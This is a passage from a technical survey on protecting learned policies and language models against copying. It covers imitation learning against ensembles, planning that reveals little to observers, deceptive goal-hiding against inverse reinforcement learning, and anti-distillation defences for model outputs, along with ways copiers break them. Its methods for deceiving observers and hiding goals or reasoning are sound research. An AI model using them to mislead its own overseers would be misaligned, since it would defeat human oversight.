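If the clone's test episodes also stop at 100 steps, the cut-off can explain only part of the gap between the clone's average and the owner's. The equality above then becomes an upper limit, because each $T_C(s)$ is at most 100. If a fraction κ of the owner's episodes are cut, the clone's average exceeds the owner's by at most 100κ. Each cut episode took 100 steps, so 100κ can't be larger than the owner's own average. The cut-off alone could therefore make the clone take at most twice as long as the owner, which for the grid is 32.5 steps, below the reported 44.27.

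Something else must have contributed. Perhaps the cap applied to the scores but not to the recordings. Suppose 3% of the owner's episodes went round in circles for about 1,030 steps. If each of those counted as only 100 in the score, the owner's average could still be 16.24, but its true average would be about 44, and a clone would learn from all the circling. Adversarial training might well find such an ensemble, because a rare loop would have little effect on the owner's capped score but would supply about 70% of the recorded steps.

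The clone might also have been tested from different starting cells, or trained on data that mixed the two policies in the wrong shares. These shares matter a lot, since equal weights turn 10 steps into 70 in the corridor. Or the clone might have always taken its most probable action instead of sampling from its learned probabilities. Such a clone can get stuck between two neighbouring cells when the most probable action in each leads to the other.

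Zhan and colleagues don't discuss the conflict with the theorem, so the cause remains unclear. One easy test would be to give the clone the time step as an input, which should remove any gap due to the cut-off, provided the recordings and the tests stop at the same point. If a gap remained, the next check would be how the researchers collected and scored the episodes. Until someone runs these checks, the experiment is weak evidence that an ensemble can make a copy permanently worse.

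### Copiers with memory

Zhan and colleagues also report a preliminary test in which the copier used a recurrent network, whose memory largely closed the gap.

Memory helps because the owner uses the same policy for the whole episode, so each action is a clue to which policy is acting. By Bayes' rule, if the owner draws policy i with probability $p_i$, then after the history $h_t$ of states and actions up to step t,

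$$P(i|h_t) = \frac{p_i \prod_{k<t} \pi_i(a_k|s_k)}{\sum_j p_j \prod_{k<t} \pi_j(a_k|s_k)}.$$

The environment's transition probabilities cancel because every policy acts in the same environment. In the corridor, a single move reveals which policy is acting. If each policy took its usual direction only 80% of the time, every move would change the odds by a factor of 4, and three moves in the same direction would make them 64 to 1.

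The copier doesn't have to calculate this or know how many policies there are. The best prediction of the next action averages the policies' action probabilities using the weights $P(i|h_t)$, so training a network to predict actions from histories favours learning something equivalent.

When the clone acts for itself, there is no hidden policy to identify, so it treats its own first move as evidence of which policy is acting. In the corridor, it turns left or right at random and then keeps going the same way, exactly as in the owner's episodes. Strauch and Veinott's result implies that such a clone can match the ensemble on any score, including a capped one. That would explain why memory helped on the grid, even if the memoryless clone failed for one of the less obvious reasons.

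An owner could redraw the policy during the episode to give the copier less time to identify which one is acting. But this also makes the owner behave more like the average policy it wants the copier to learn. If the corridor robot tossed its coin at every step, the robot itself would take 70 steps.

A copier who has separated the policies can also improve on them. For example, if the copier knows both routes out of the corridor and can measure their lengths in a simulator, they will take the shorter one from each cell. The copier then learns more from the ensemble than they would have from a single policy.

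#### When the secret is about the world

Memory can mislead a copier if the hidden draw affects the task as well as the target's behaviour. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five levers, where the correct lever varies between episodes. The target knows which lever is correct, but the copier sees only the target's choices and unreliable feedback after each pull.

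Suppose the target picks the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. A clone trained on the target's histories starts by pulling a lever at random, then treats that pull as if the target had made it. This multiplies that lever's odds against any other by 0.9/0.025, or 36, while negative feedback divides them by only 4. Each failed pull of a wrong lever therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by nine. In settings like this, Swamy and colleagues found that the clone repeated its first choice indefinitely and was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps.

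They call this *latching*. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the same failure as a delusion, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task, and notes that it arises only when a hidden factor connects actions with observations. An adversarial ensemble has a hidden draw, but it doesn't affect the environment. A clone that latches onto one of the ensemble's policies loses nothing, because that policy works equally well in every episode.

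Private information can therefore protect a policy in a way that a secret coin toss can't. In a simulated running task where only the target knew the required speed, Swamy and colleagues found that behavioural cloning did worse with the last five steps as input than with the current state alone. But this protection works only against copiers who learn from recordings. Those who can query the target, or practise in the environment, learn to correct their early mistakes. In the lever task, such a copier matched the target whenever the feedback contained any information.

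Randomising the target's actions would weaken even this protection. If the target picked the correct lever only 40% of the time, the clone's own pull would multiply the odds by about 2.7 instead of 36. Negative feedback would then outweigh the evidence from that pull, and the clone would move to another lever. In Swamy and colleagues' simulations, cloning succeeded over a wider range of feedback error rates when the target was less reliable.

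### Later work

Zhan and colleagues announced further work in other domains, but no follow-up seems to have appeared. There also seems to be no published test of adversarial ensembles in continuous control.

Such a test could easily mislead. Suppose one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right. A clone that minimises squared error and outputs a single steering angle will learn the average and drive into the obstacle. Adversarial training does not cause this failure, and a copier can avoid it by using one of the now common methods that represent several distinct actions. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, including diffusion policies and a recurrent network that outputs a mixture of action distributions. The recurrent network would also have the memory it needs to tell the policies apart.

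Kalra and colleagues studied a different problem, how easily small disturbances to the input disrupt cloned policies. Most of the cloning methods were highly vulnerable, and disturbances designed against one often worked on others. This might somewhat reassure a policy's owner, but the policy has still been copied, and the copy's fragility may not matter to someone who uses it to prepare attacks on the original.

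An owner who publishes recordings could alter them first to mislead copiers. This would not reduce the policy's return, because the episodes would already be over. The owner cannot do this when a robot works in public, because the observer makes the recording.

Other researchers have concentrated on recognising stolen policies. Amir and colleagues use a watermark for robots on video, while *FLARE* (2023) uses a fingerprint, which requires no change to the policy. The owner finds input disturbances that cause the policy to take particular wrong actions, then checks whether a suspect policy makes the same mistakes. The method is meant to catch thieves who take the policy itself and modify it. *FLARE* leaves copies made by imitation to future work, as well as building an effective attack to test against. A fingerprint might survive imitation, because adversarial examples can transfer between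 a copy and its target. A copy of an ensemble would be harder to recognise, because it could inherit mistakes from several policies.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* observed in 2025 that there is little research on the attacks. This may be one reason so few people have tried to build policies that resist imitation.

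## Planning behaviour that reveals little to an observer

Since at least 2006, planning researchers have studied the related problem of how an agent can do its job while revealing as little as possible to an observer. CRoP trades performance for secrecy one state at a time, while the planning methods choose the action probabilities for all states together by solving an optimisation problem with a limit on lost performance. Depending on the method, they hide the agent's next action, its probabilities of moving between states, or its goal.

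### Maximum entropy with a minimum reward

Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006) wrote *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* with patrols in mind. If drones or airport inspectors follow a fixed schedule, an attacker can learn it and strike between patrols. They measured unpredictability by *entropy*, the average of −ln of the probability of the action taken. Entropy is 0 when the action is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin toss.

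Let x(s,a) be the policy's occupancy measure and x(s) the expected number of visits to state s. The owner solves

$$\max_x\; -\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\ln\frac{x(s,a)}{x(s)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \ge E_{min},$$

where r(s,a) is the reward and $E_{min}$ the least total reward the owner will accept. The visits must also satisfy the flow equation from the analysis of ensembles, which is linear in x. Since x(s,a)/x(s) is the probability of the action, the objective adds up the entropy of every decision in an episode.

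This objective is concave, although Paruchuri and colleagues say it is neither convex nor concave. Suppose an owner secretly draws one of two policies. An observer who doesn't know which was drawn is, on average, at least as uncertain about the next action as one who does. Blending the visits of two policies therefore gives at least the average of their entropies, which makes the objective concave. The best policy can then be found in reasonable time, because the constraints are linear. If the paper's claim were right, no known method would be sure to do this. The claim does hold for a second objective they tried, which adds up the entropies of all states without weighting them by visits.

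Their two approximations use only linear programmes. The first, CRLP, mixes the visits of the best deterministic policy with those of a policy that acts uniformly at random. Reward is linear in the visits, so the random policy's share is simply

$$\beta = \frac{E^* - E_{min}}{E^* - E_{rand}},$$

where $E^*$ and $E_{rand}$ are the two policies' rewards. The second, BRLP, requires every action in every state to have at least β times its probability under the random policy, and searches for the β that gives the required reward.

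The two-state task from the beginning shows how the solutions differ. In the table, the agent starts in A and the owner accepts a 5% loss of return. The entropies discount later steps just as the return does.

| Method | Stays in A | Leaves B | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact optimum | 15% | 1.9% | 1.43 |
| CRLP | 12% | 2.2% | 1.42 |
| BRLP | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.30 |
| CRoP with ρ = 1 | 34% | 0% | 1.07 |

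The exact optimum randomises more in A, where mistakes are cheap, but it doesn't leave B completely predictable.

Paruchuri and colleagues compared their methods on ten randomly generated patrol tasks with 28 to 40 states. CRLP was four times as fast as BRLP but reached about 18% less entropy. Solving the full problem gave only 10% more entropy than BRLP and took seven times as long. The policies reached maximum entropy only when the owner gave up about half of the reward. Teams of two drones could randomise less, because they lost a lot of reward if one shot left and the other right.

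The attacker in these experiments asks yes-or-no questions about the agent's next action, starting with the most likely one. If four actions are equally likely, this takes 2.25 questions on average. If one has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, it takes 1.5. Paruchuri and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the policy, from long observation or espionage, and so can order the questions this way. Their method therefore protects the next action from an attacker who, in effect, already has a copy of the policy.

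### Unpredictable but easy to learn

*Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) replaces the minimum reward with a task written in temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "visit the depot, then the gate, and never enter the yard". It gives a polynomial-time algorithm based on convex optimisation, which first has to check whether a best policy exists, because an agent can sometimes increase its entropy without limit by taking longer.

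For example, suppose that at each step a robot at a charging station waits with probability q and otherwise leaves for good. The table shows the total entropy of its decisions and the typical error in an observer's estimate of q from an episode of average length.

| q | Average steps | Total entropy | Observer's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.25 | 0.09 |
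| 0.99 | 100 | 5.60 | 0.01 |

Raising q makes the robot's departure time harder to predict but also makes its policy easier to learn. A robot that must eventually leave can always increase its entropy by waiting longer, so no policy achieves maximum entropy.

One remedy is to maximise entropy per step, which *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2022) does for agents that run indefinitely. Waiting with probability 0.99 then scores only 0.06 nats, against 0.69 for a coin toss. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) instead maximises total entropy, subject to a minimum reward, for agents with noisy sensors. Neither objective accounts for how many observations the agent gives the observer.

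### Counting what each observation gives away

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an observer who sees the agent move from state to state and tries to estimate the probability of each move.

They start from *Fisher information*, which measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For an event with probability p, a single observation carries 1/(p(1 − p)), and the information from independent observations adds up. The *Cramér-Rao bound* then limits any unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. After n observations, its variance is at least

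$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Simple counting achieves this bound, which is why the fidelity copier in the earlier example needed about 900 observations.

A state can lead to several others, so Karabag and colleagues combine the probabilities $p_q$ of all its successors q into a single number, the *transition information*:

$$\iota = \frac{1}{\sum_q p_q(1-p_q)}.$$

The value is 2 for an even split between two successor states and 5.6 for a split of 90% to 10%. It is infinite if the next state is certain, because one observation then gives the exact answer.

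The agent's total leak is the sum, over observed states, of expected visits times transition information. The owner minimises it subject to the flow constraints and a minimum probability of reaching the goal. The problem is convex in the expected visits because the sum in the denominator is concave and positive, so its reciprocal is convex, and weighting by visits preserves convexity. At the charging station, where the robot waits with probability q, the leak is 1/(2q(1 − q)²). It is smallest at q = 1/3 and about 1,500 times as large at q = 0.99.

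#### Why an even split isn't the best choice

Karabag and colleagues give an example with four states. At the first, action α leads to a second observed state and action β avoids it. At the second, the agent chooses between two ways of finishing. An even split is best there and leaks 2 units per visit. If the agent takes α with probability p, the total leak is

$$\frac{1}{2p(1-p)} + 2p.$$

The first term is smallest at p = 0.5, where the total is 3.00. But a smaller p means fewer visits to the second state, so the least revealing policy is slightly less random than it could be. Karabag and colleagues' solution takes α with probability 0.38 and β with 0.62, which leaks 2.88. (Minimising the formula gives 0.387, with the same leak to two decimal places.)

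The benefit to the owner depends on which errors matter to the observer. After a large number n of episodes, the sum of squared errors in the observer's estimated probabilities is about 1.79/n for the 38% policy and 1.50/n for the even split. The error is larger under the 38% policy because the observer sees fewer examples of the second state.

A copier should weight the error in each state by how often the copy will go there. The copy visits the second state as rarely as the target did, so the weighting cancels the shortage of examples. If each observed state turns up many times in the recording, the weighted total is about

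$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_w \sum_q p_q(1-p_q),$$

where w runs over the observed states the agent visits. The number of visits has dropped out. The result is 0.97/n for the 38% policy and 1.00/n for the even split, so against a copier the even split is slightly better after all. Avoiding observed states mainly hinders someone who wants to know what the agent would do in places it rarely goes.

Karabag and colleagues relate leak to error through a lower bound on the observer's total squared error. If every episode visits every observed state, the bound is the square of the number of those states, divided by the total leak. If some episodes miss a state, the bound can mislead, because it counts a state the observer never sees as adding no error. In the four-state example, bounding each state's error after one episode and adding the results gives 0.66 for the 38% policy and 0.75 for the even split,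 which ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Two assumptions make the method look stronger against a copier than it is. The first is that the observer sees only state transitions, not actions, so randomness in the environment counts as concealment. In the two-state task, a policy that always chooses to move from A reaches B 80% of the time and has a transition information of 3.1, but a copier who sees the action itself needs only one observation. The second is that the observer's estimates are unbiased. A neural network that pools evidence from similar states gives biased estimates, which can be more accurate than the bound allows.

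#### Tests on grids

In Karabag and colleagues' first simulation, an agent crossed four connected regions of 20 × 20 cells, and each move had a 20% chance of not going where the agent intended. The agent leaked 152 units over 82 observed steps, or 1.86 per step. Moving to all four neighbours with equal probability would leak only 1.33 per step, but the journey would be far longer. The agent instead randomised only among moves towards the goal.

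Hiding parts of the regions from the observer reduced the total leak only from 152 to 146, because the agent often had to detour through observed cells to reach the hidden ones. The agent also kept leaving regions by the same bridge, because the measure covers single steps and not the overall route. When Karabag and colleagues added a penalty for predictable exits, the agent varied its bridges, but the number of observed steps rose to 98.

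The second simulation compared the method with entropy maximisation on an 11 × 11 grid. The maximum entropy was again unbounded, so the researchers capped the expected length of an episode. With a cap of 15 steps, the two methods behaved alike. With caps of 60 and 120, the entropy-maximising agent wandered through the observed cells, which gave the observer enough examples to learn its probabilities.

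All of this assumes that the policy's probabilities stay fixed in the observed states. Karabag and colleagues suggest that an agent could deceive an observer by changing its policy over time, but they leave that to later work.

### Hiding the goal

An observer can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve, and randomising the policy can make this easier. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) proves that the policies Paruchuri and colleagues look for also solve *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which rewards an agent for entropy as well as for doing its task. Such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where Q includes the entropy bonus from later steps and τ sets how random the policy is. The log-odds between two actions therefore reveal the difference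 in their Q-values, up to the scale τ.

The exact optimum for the two-state task has log-odds of 1.76 in A and 3.93 in B. An observer who knows how the owner planned it can infer that a wrong action loses 2.2 times as much reward in B as in A. The true ratio, without the entropy bonus, is 2.16. A deterministic policy would have shown only which action is better in each state. The 2024 paper concludes more generally that if two rewards lead to the same maximum-entropy policy, they rank all policies in the same order.

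#### Inverse-inverse reinforcement learning

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, studied a radar that adapts to its target. The target tries to work out what the radar is maximising so that it can jam the radar. In each round, the target's manoeuvres determine how much of the radar's resources it takes to improve each kind of accuracy, and the radar chooses the most useful combination that its resources allow.

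The observer uses Afriat's theorem, a result from economics about inferring a consumer's preferences from purchases, to turn the recorded prices and choices into a set of linear inequalities. If the inequalities have a solution, some utility function explains all the choices, and the observer obtains the set of all such functions. The radar's true utility is always in that set. Its *margin* M measures by how much it satisfies the inequalities.

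The radar changes its choices so that its true utility lies near the edge of the set and looks like a poor explanation. Writing $b_k^*$ for its best choice in round k and $b_k$ for the one it makes, it solves

$$\min_b \sum_k \left[u(b_k^*) - u(b_k)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad M(b) \le (1-\eta)\,M(b^*).$$

At η = 0 the radar hides nothing, and at η = 1 the margin has to be zero. (One remark in the paper reverses the scale, but its equations and figures agree with *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which restates the method.)

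A small example shows how much utility this can lose. A sensor with a budget of 1 divides its effort between two tasks, and its utility is $\sqrt{b_1}+\sqrt{b_2}$. In one round the tasks are priced at 1 and 2 per unit, and in the next the prices swap. The best choice each time is 0.67 units of the cheap task and 0.17 of the expensive one. If the sensor ignores prices and buys a third of a unit of each in both rounds, its margin falls to zero and it loses 5.7% of its utility. If it moves only halfway, to 0.5 units of the cheap task and 0.25 of the expensive one, it loses 1.4%, because utility is nearly flat near its maximum.

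In simulations with 50 rounds, Pattanayak and colleagues likewise found that small losses of performance confused the observer considerably, and *Meta-Cognition* (2022) reports the same pattern. The method finds the smallest loss for a chosen amount of masking, but that loss may not be small. A second version is designed for an observer with noisy measurements, who tests whether the radar is maximising anything at all. The radar gives up some performance to raise the chance that the observer wrongly concludes it is not. In the extreme case, the radar makes the same choice in every round, like the sensor that ignores prices.

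*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same three researchers, coined the term in its title. Here the radar hides its budget instead of its utility by overspending or underspending slightly, so the method suits a soft limit such as a power allowance better than a physical limit. The paper also bounds the chance that masking fails when the radar itself has noisy information. The bound approaches 1 as that noise disappears, which is when masking should be most reliable, so it is of little use for accurate radars.

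Both papers assume that the observer doesn't suspect masking. An observer who did could look near the edge of the set. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and treats the problem as a zero-sum game. The informed player knows that its opponent is trying to infer the objective, and the opponent knows that it may be hidden.

#### Steering the observer to a false goal

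*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) returns the idea to Markov decision processes by adding a term to the owner's objective that rewards deceptive patterns of state visits. *Diversionary* deception moves the visits away from those of the best policy, and *targeted* deception moves them towards a pattern that suggests a particular false goal. *Equivocal* deception makes visits to real and decoy goals equally frequent.

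Diversionary deception adds a bonus to the objective, equal to a weight λ times the squared distance between the new policy's visits and the original policy's. The original policy earns no bonus, so the new policy can lose reward only if the bonus makes up for it. The lost reward is therefore at most λ times the greatest possible squared distance.

In the simulations, an attacker applied inverse reinforcement learning to 500 recorded trajectories to find the one or two real agents among five. Without deception, an attacker using a deep network found a real agent in 99 or 100 of 100 runs. With diversionary deception at λ = 0.4, it never found one, and with targeted deception it always chose the intended decoys. The system kept at least 98% of its reward in every case. For one test system, the theorem guarantees only about two-thirds of the reward at λ = 0.4.

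Deception reduced the total reward only slightly, in large part because Kim and colleagues gave the decoys only 1% of the real agents' rewards. Making a decoy behave oddly therefore sacrifices almost no reward, but the owner of a single policy has no decoys to use this way. More deception wasn't always better. In one scenario, raising λ to 0.9 let the attacker find the real agent in 42 of 100 runs.

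Diversionary deception also does nothing to hide the policy. Its objective is a convex function of the visits, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region. The corners correspond to policies that are deterministic in all the states they visit, with at most one exception because of an extra constraint on reaching the goals. If the optimiser finds the true optimum, the attacker is wrong about the reward, but a copier can learn the action in nearly every visited state by observing that state once.

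### Which secret a copier needs

A copier who only wants performance doesn't need to predict the next action or know the reward. Apprenticeship learning, one of the three methods Kim and colleagues' attacker used, shows why. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of each state and action, with unknown weights w. It then looks for a policy whose expected feature totals $\phi_C$ are within a distance ε of the target's totals $\phi_T$. The difference in return is

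$$J_T - J_C = w\cdot(\phi_T - \phi_C) \le \lVert w\rVert\,\varepsilon.$$

The copier does not need to recover the reward weights w. A policy that matches the target's feature totals earns about the same return, even if the method's estimate of w is completely wrong. When the target keeps 98% of its reward while deceiving the observer, the copy also keeps about 98%.

As with CRoP, a clone of Paruchuri and colleagues' policy eventually earns what the owner earns, so the copier gets at least $E_{min}$ too.

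Of the three secrets, the action probabilities matter most to this copier, mainly because they show which action is best. Maximum-entropy planning reveals the best action easily because, unlike a CRoP policy with a low δ, it always gives the highest probability to the action with the highest Q-value, counting the entropy bonus. In the two-state task, the exact optimum moves from A 85% of the time, so a majority vote over five observations has at least a 95% chance of identifying that action. Karabag and colleagues' method can hide the best action better, because it need not favour one of two actions that are equally likely to reach the goal. But if only reaching the goal matters, the copier does equally well with either.

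Hiding the reward is more useful when the copier wants to do more than reproduce the recorded behaviour. A clone of a delivery robot's policy works in the building where the copier recorded the robot. To train a policy that delivers in a different building, or finds a faster route than the robot takes, the copier needs to know what counts as a good delivery. A copier who inferred a false reward would train the new policy for the wrong task.

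## Perturbing the outputs of language models against imitation

Anyone who pays for access to a language model can record its outputs. Since 2025, researchers have developed several defences that alter these outputs to make them less useful for training a copy, while keeping the model useful to customers.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. When developers train a model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

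A copier records the original model's outputs and trains another model to predict each token from the text before it. This is behavioural cloning with tokens as actions. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) draws the same connection. It also proves that if the original model samples tokens with its ordinary probabilities, this training follows, on average, the same gradient as training on the full probabilities.

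Text makes copying easier in several ways. The copier has a perfect replica of the environment and can often work out the reward by checking the answer. The state contains every earlier action, so the copy already has the memory it would need against an ensemble that draws a policy in secret. However, long texts rarely repeat, so the copier has to pool evidence across states instead of taking a vote in each one.

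### Antidistillation sampling

Many models write out a long *reasoning trace* before they answer, and a copier can see every step. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the target chooses its tokens so that the trace still tends to reach the right answer but makes poor training data.

The owner doesn't know which model the copier will train, so the method uses a stand-in called the *proxy*, with parameters θ. Let ℓ(θ) be the proxy's prediction loss on a held-out set of the target's normal traces. Training the proxy on a token x moves its parameters a small step in the direction ∇ln p(x;θ). For each unit of step size, the held-out loss changes by

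$$\Delta(x) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ln p(x;\theta).$$

If Δ(x) is positive, learning to write x makes the proxy worse at the task.

Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But Δ(x) is also the rate at which ln p(x;θ) changes when the parameters move along g = ∇ℓ(θ), so the owner can keep two slightly shifted copies of the proxy and compute

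$$\Delta(x) \approx \frac{\ln p(x;\theta+\epsilon g) - \ln p(x;\theta-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}.$$

Running each copy once gives the score for every possible token. A token gets a high score if a proxy would be more likely to produce it after becoming worse at the task.

The target then draws its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\Delta(x)\right).$$

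Here $p_T$ is the target's original probability, the temperature τ sets how random the output is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1, and λΔ is 0.5 higher for one token than for the only alternative. The defence would raise that token's probability from 40% to 52%, but from 1% to only 1.6%. The method therefore mostly changes choices that were nearly even, much as CRoP only allows actions with near-best Q-values. Unlike CRoP, it favours the alternatives that should harm the copier most.

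Savani and colleagues used a target with 7 billion parameters, and a proxy and a copy with 3 billion each, from different model families. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, lowering the target's accuracy from 90% to 89% reduced the copy's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, lowering the target's accuracy by about 4% reduced the copy's from 52% to as little as 40%.

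They also tried raising the temperature, which makes the target more random without aiming at the copier. For the same loss of accuracy on MMLU, the copy stayed at about 52%. In another comparison, the target's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the copy did worse than a model with no distillation. With antidistillation sampling, the target could keep 70% accuracy. This suggests that randomness protects a policy much better when the owner aims it at what the copier is trying to learn.

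The copy can perform far below the target because it is a small model trained on a limited recording. A copier who could imitate the defended target perfectly would still match its 89%. The defence makes the target harder to learn from, and more data or a larger model could reduce its effect.

The method itself does not guarantee a limit on how much accuracy the owner loses. By Pinsker's inequality, accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2) if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the defended and original distributions of whole outputs is at most κ. But guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5 points this way requires a κ of at most 0.005, which averages five millionths per token in a 1,000-token output. In practice, an owner would have to choose λ by measuring accuracy. The proxy also roughly doubled the computation per output in these experiments. In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*,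 co-author Zico Kolter said the approach was not yet practical.

### Changing the trace after the answer

Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), also from 2025, alters the target itself. According to *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the owner retrains the target's last layer so that its token probabilities move away from a proxy student's.

Final-answer accuracy doesn't capture some of the harm these defences do to users. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical traces with nonsense tokens and repeated loops, while DOGe's traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples of antidistillation sampling in which the answer is right but the reasoning is incoherent or switches language. A customer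 who wants to check the reasoning gets a worse product, even if accuracy hasn't changed. Both papers propose competing defences, so their choice of examples may be unflattering.

An owner can leave the answer unchanged by letting the target finish its reasoning normally, then rewriting the trace before the user sees it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) does this while trying to preserve the information a reader needs. It points out that passages in which a model talks to itself contain little reasoning but are hard for a copy to predict. Copies with up to 32 billion parameters performed worse when trained on the rewritten traces. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) instead makes the presentation more complicated, to make the underlying reasoning harder for a copy to learn.

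Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite the traces. According to their abstract, as quoted by the website OpenTrain, this strongly affected copies without reducing the target's accuracy, and sometimes improved it. However, Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting can make the traces much less readable.

### Copiers who adapt

Most of these tests assume that the copier trains on every trace equally. Allouah and colleagues instead let the copier estimate, at each training step, how much learning from a trace would reduce the copy's loss on separate validation problems. If v is this estimated benefit, the trace gets a weight proportional to $e^{\eta v}$, where η sets how selective the copier is. The estimate v is essentially Δ with the sign reversed, so the copier uses the defence's own calculation to counteract the defence. One trace that got a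 low weight repeated the word "raiding" over and over.

Allouah and colleagues also propose a cheaper defence, called *product of experts*. It draws tokens with probability proportional to

$$p_T(x)^{1-\gamma}\,p_P(x)^{\gamma},$$

where $p_P$ is the proxy's probability. This avoids tokens that the target rates much more highly than the weaker proxy does, since those are likely to contain what the copier lacks. It can also damage the target's output. With only two possible tokens and γ = 0.65, if the target gives the better one 80% and the proxy gives it 20%, the defended target writes it only 40% of the time.

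The table shows their results on GSM8K and on the harder problems in MATH. The "ordinary copy" weights all traces equally, and the "adaptive copy" uses the new weights.

| Problems | Defence | Target | Ordinary copy | Adaptive copy | Time to generate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 times |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 times |
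| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 times |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0 times |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 times |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 times |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling reduced the ordinary copy's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive copy's by only 5.2. The target lost 5.1 points, about as much as the adaptive copy. The trade-off was better on MATH, where the target lost 0.6 points and the adaptive copy lost 1.8, but the copy's result has a standard error of about one point. The copier used only traces that the target had already produced, so one who could choose new questions might recover more of the lost accuracy.

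Javaheri and colleagues gave the copier a different advantage, further reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. They compared copies made from traces with different strengths of antidistillation and averaged accuracy over three sets of mathematics problems. The percentages in the first column are reductions relative to the target's original accuracy.

| Recording | Qwen 0.5B after cloning | Qwen 0.5B after further training | Llama 3B after cloning | Llama 3B after further training |
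| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended target | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Target loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Target loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Target loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

They conclude from the smaller model, Qwen, that further training can break the defence. But after further training, even the undefended recording improved Qwen's result by only 0.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, so the defence had almost nothing to protect.

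Llama is the more informative case. The undefended recording added 3.6 points, and the defence removed the whole gain. The copy from the mildest defence shown finished 2 points below a model trained without a recording. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may simply be the effect of learning from a worse target. They also consider a 10% loss of accuracy too large for a commercial model, and weaker settings did not noticeably harm the Llama copy. Savani and colleagues had found a large effect with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The two experiments used different targets, problems and training methods, so it isn't clear how far either result generalises.

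Javaheri and colleagues have stronger evidence against another defence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use. Their models return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. The researchers had a weak model write plausible full traces from these summaries and the final answers. On hard problems, after further training, copies trained on these reconstructions did about as well as copies trained on the original traces. When the weak model wrote traces without the summaries, the copies gained nothing, so the useful information must have come from the target.

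Reinforcement learning helps a copier because the copy doesn't have to be reliable at first. If the copy solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries, and training can then reinforce the successful attempt. If it solves the problem on only 0.001% of attempts, that chance falls to about 0.1%. To stop a copier who uses reinforcement learning, a defence has to keep the copy from ever finding the solution, rather than just make it less accurate.

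### Using up the copier's queries

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste the queries of copiers who draw new questions from earlier answers. For each field, the owner prepares 1,500 questions with true but useless answers, such as details of obsolete medical theories, and each answer mentions three of the other topics. When a user's session looks suspicious, the target adds a sentence about one of these topics to its normal answer. A copier who follows it up enters a network of questions that never leads back to anything useful.

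In the medical test, copies made with 500 queries agreed with the target on 54.1% of exam questions with the defence and 62.3% without it. With 1,000 queries, the figures were 57.2% and 68.5%. The defence more than doubled the number of queries needed to reach 62.3% agreement. The difference fell to 8.1 points at 2,000 queries, as the copier began to run out of useless questions.

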